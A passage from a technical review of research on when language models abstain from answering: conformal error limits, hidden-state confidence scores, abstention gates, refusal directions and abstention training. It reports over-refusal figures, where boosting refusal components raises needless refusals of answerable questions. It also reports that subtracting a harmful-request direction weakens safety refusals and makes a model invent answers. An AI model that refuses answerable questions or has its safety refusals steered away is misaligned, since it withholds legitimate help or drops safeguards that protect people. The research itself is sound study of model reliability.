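A developer can instead fix the acceptable error rate and let calibration determine how often the system answers. A method by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, described by Xu and colleagues, limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. With a 10% limit in the worked example, a system with a perfect score can answer 700 questions, 600 of them correctly. With a useless score, it must abstain on 750 questions chosen at random and can answer only 250, 100 of them incorrectly. Both systems stay within the limit, but the second does so only by abstaining more, and 40% of the answers it gives are still wrong.

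Limiting the error rate among the answers given is harder. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a result by Kotte for methods that assume nothing about how the data are distributed. If the model's error rate μ is above the target α, any such method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For an error rate of 40% and a target of 10%, that is one third.

Only a perfect score could meet the target with so little abstention. The familiarity score in the worked example could not meet it at any threshold that let the model answer questions about familiar subjects, because 25% of those answers are wrong and the score does not identify which ones.

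### A score from feed-forward updates

Xu and colleagues base their own score mainly on how feed-forward steps, also called MLPs, update the hidden state. They theorize that an answer is more reliable when the knowledge stored in these steps has shaped it.

They first measure how much an update contributes to the new hidden state. If e is the old state and m is the update, the contribution is

contribution = gain(m) / (gain(m) + gain(e))

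where gain(m) = ‖e + m‖₁ − ‖e‖₁ and gain(e) = ‖e + m‖₁ − ‖m‖₁, with negative values set to zero. For e = (3, 1) and m = (1, 2), the L1 norm is 7 for the sum, 4 for the old state and 3 for the update. The gains are therefore 3 and 4, and the contribution is 3/7, or 0.43. Halving the update lowers it to 0.27, but multiplying both vectors by ten leaves it unchanged. The measure thus reflects the update's size relative to the hidden state.

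They also measure how far the update turns the hidden state (18 degrees in this example) and how closely the state aligns with the average states for right and wrong answers. They call the wrong answers "out-of-distribution", although they select them by correctness rather than familiarity.

From these measurements, the method computes each token's Mahalanobis distance from the right answers and from the wrong ones. A small trained model then combines both distances with the token's probability, so the final score depends partly on the language model's confidence. The method also needs many labels. Half of each dataset supplied the reference answers, and another 30% trained the small model.

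The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers by Gemma-3-4B.

| Dataset | Best of eight other scores | Score by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Simple Questions | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SciQ | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |

With conformal abstention, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were right, more than with any of the other scores. But none of those other scores came from a linear probe trained on hidden states, so it is unclear whether the geometric measurements add anything to such a probe. Each dataset also supplied its own training questions, so the results do not show how well the score transfers to new subjects.

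Randomly scrambling any one group of measurements lowered performance by about the same amount, which suggests that both the size and direction of the updates matter. The combination of contribution and rotation was larger for right answers, which fits the idea that missing knowledge weakens activations. But Wang and colleagues found the opposite for arithmetic, where updates in late layers stayed larger for unfamiliar problems.

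### A gate for missing context

Luo and colleagues use a simpler score. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they take a fixed direction between two average hidden states. One average is over questions whose passage contains the answer, and the other is over questions whose passage does not. The system abstains when a new hidden state scores low along this direction.

The experiments test whether a model can detect missing context rather than missing knowledge. The model reads a passage, and the gate classifies whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question. The direction may not respond to a question asked without a passage, such as when Wilson Brown was born, because answering it depends on the model's own knowledge.

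The table compares ways of making this judgement with Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the share of correct judgements, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Same dataset as in training | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without training | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Fixed direction | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Small network trained to edit hidden states | 0.842 | 0.678 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 0.912 | 0.689 |

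The two trained methods did best on the dataset they had learned from, but on new datasets they did worse than asking the model. The fixed direction lost only 2.3 points. It comes from two averages and involves no optimisation, so it has fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of one dataset.

The good transfer depends partly on how they set the threshold. Half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable, so they could use the median score on the new dataset as the threshold. In the worked example, where only 200 of the 1,000 questions are unfamiliar, a median threshold would withhold 500 answers. A developer who does not know the share of unanswerable questions would need labels to set the threshold.

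Other changes to a model can interfere with a gate. Luo and colleagues added a small network to Qwen2.5-1.5B that edits hidden states to improve the model's answers. On a dataset not used to train the network or find the direction, the edits lowered the direction's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836. A second network, trained to reconstruct the original hidden states, raised it to 0.888.

The combined system answers or abstains in a single forward pass. On a reasoning test, it made the right choice in 75% of cases, compared with 38% for the original model, which never abstained. The researchers created the missing-context cases by replacing sentences with unrelated text. They acknowledge that the direction can detect traces of this replacement in an early layer, before the model could have judged whether it had enough information.

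### Why a model can hold the signal and still answer

A model may distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions internally but rarely decline, because the difference has to be large enough to change its first token. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure this with

margin = highest logit among tokens that start an answer − highest logit among tokens that start a refusal

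A positive margin favours answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones, which either had no definitive answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The margin separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.81, but 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin. If a model's margin is about 6 for answerable questions and about 1 for unanswerable ones, the AUROC can be perfect even though the model answers everything, because both margins are positive.

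Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward steps, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. This differs from the circuit Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default.

Strengthening the components that favour declining to answer, by up to three times, reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the researchers multiplied these components' output by 1,000. At that strength, almost nothing else in the hidden state remains after normalisation, so competing signals from earlier layers cannot fully explain why the models still answered.

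A small external classifier trained on the same components' contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also reduced needless refusals to 12.7%. Part of the improvement may come from the threshold, which the researchers tuned for the classifier but left at zero for the margin. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which make up most of the remaining errors in the worked example.

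#### Directions that control refusal

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant words. One pair consisted of a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and a question about who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They then computed a direction for each reason by taking the difference between the average hidden states for the two sides of the pairs.

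In Qwen3-4B, adding the directions in the middle layers made the model decline more questions that were ambiguous or about invented things, but also more answerable ones. Subtracting them made it decline less. The directions overlap slightly, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 in the layers where they worked best. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a film role it had previously expressed uncertainty about. Weakening safety refusals could therefore also cause more invented answers.

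These experiments show that the directions can control refusal, but not that they would work as detectors on ordinary questions. The test questions were constructed in the same way as those used to define the directions, and the knowledge pairs compare real things with invented ones. The study covers only two small models.

#### Confidence and the decision to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence influences its decision to abstain. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added that option and told the model to be cautious, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy rose only to 69.1% on the questions it answered.

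When GPT-4o could abstain, its right answers fell from 637 to 300 and its wrong answers from 363 to 134, so abstention removed more right answers than wrong ones. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention better than question difficulty or subject matter did, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. But confidence accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in abstention on the study's measure.

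To test for causation, the researchers changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B along a direction between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as the hidden state, far smaller than the vectors Ferrando and colleagues needed to change refusals. However, the researchers had defined high confidence partly by a low probability of choosing the abstention option, so the direction may also represent abstention.

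Accuracy among Gemma's answers changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. A probe on its hidden states separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the model had little information about its errors. Making a model decline more often cannot add that information.

Instructions are an unreliable way to set the threshold. When Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma. They had to try 20 rewordings, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold.

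### An external gate or a trained refusal

Developers can also train a model to decline, which builds the decision into its weights. Comparing the two approaches is difficult because a model can reduce its errors simply by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compare methods that answer the same share of questions. They split the error rate among the answers given into

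error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original error rate and c is the share of questions answered. A is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

In the worked example, r₀ is 0.40 and c is 0.74. The gate does not change any answers, so A is 0. Of the 260 withheld answers, 200 would have been wrong, so D is 0.77. The formula gives 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, as before.

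TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstention in between, produced fewer errors than a gate on the original model because it improved the model's answers. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Across three models and three question sets, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a gate based on semantic entropy.

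Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and then added a gate. The table compares this approach with three forms of abstention training. In each comparison, the gated model answers the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain. Both gates use a probe on hidden states.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Gate on the original model | Accuracy training plus gate |
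|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training plus a gate has only a small and uneven advantage over TruthRL. Compared with the average of three TruthRL versions with different rewards for abstention, its error rate was about 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but 0.3 points higher on the two other models. Training also weakened several other confidence scores, especially in Llama, and the probes had to be refitted afterward. The gates evaluate an answer only after the model has written it, so this comparison provides little evidence about a signal read at the end of the prompt.

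The clearest benefit of a gate is that a developer can change its threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's training fixed the share of questions the model answered. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention moved that share by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. A gate is also easier to replace when it fails on a new subject, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that judgements trained into a model can transfer poorly.

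Training a model to abstain also has practical advantages. The model still abstains when other people run it, and they don't need access to its hidden states. Training can also work without correctness labels. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the original model's token probabilities instead, which separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86. It fine-tunes the model to reply "I'm not sure" where its confidence was low and to keep its own answer where it was high. But this also trains the model to repeat its most confident mistakes.
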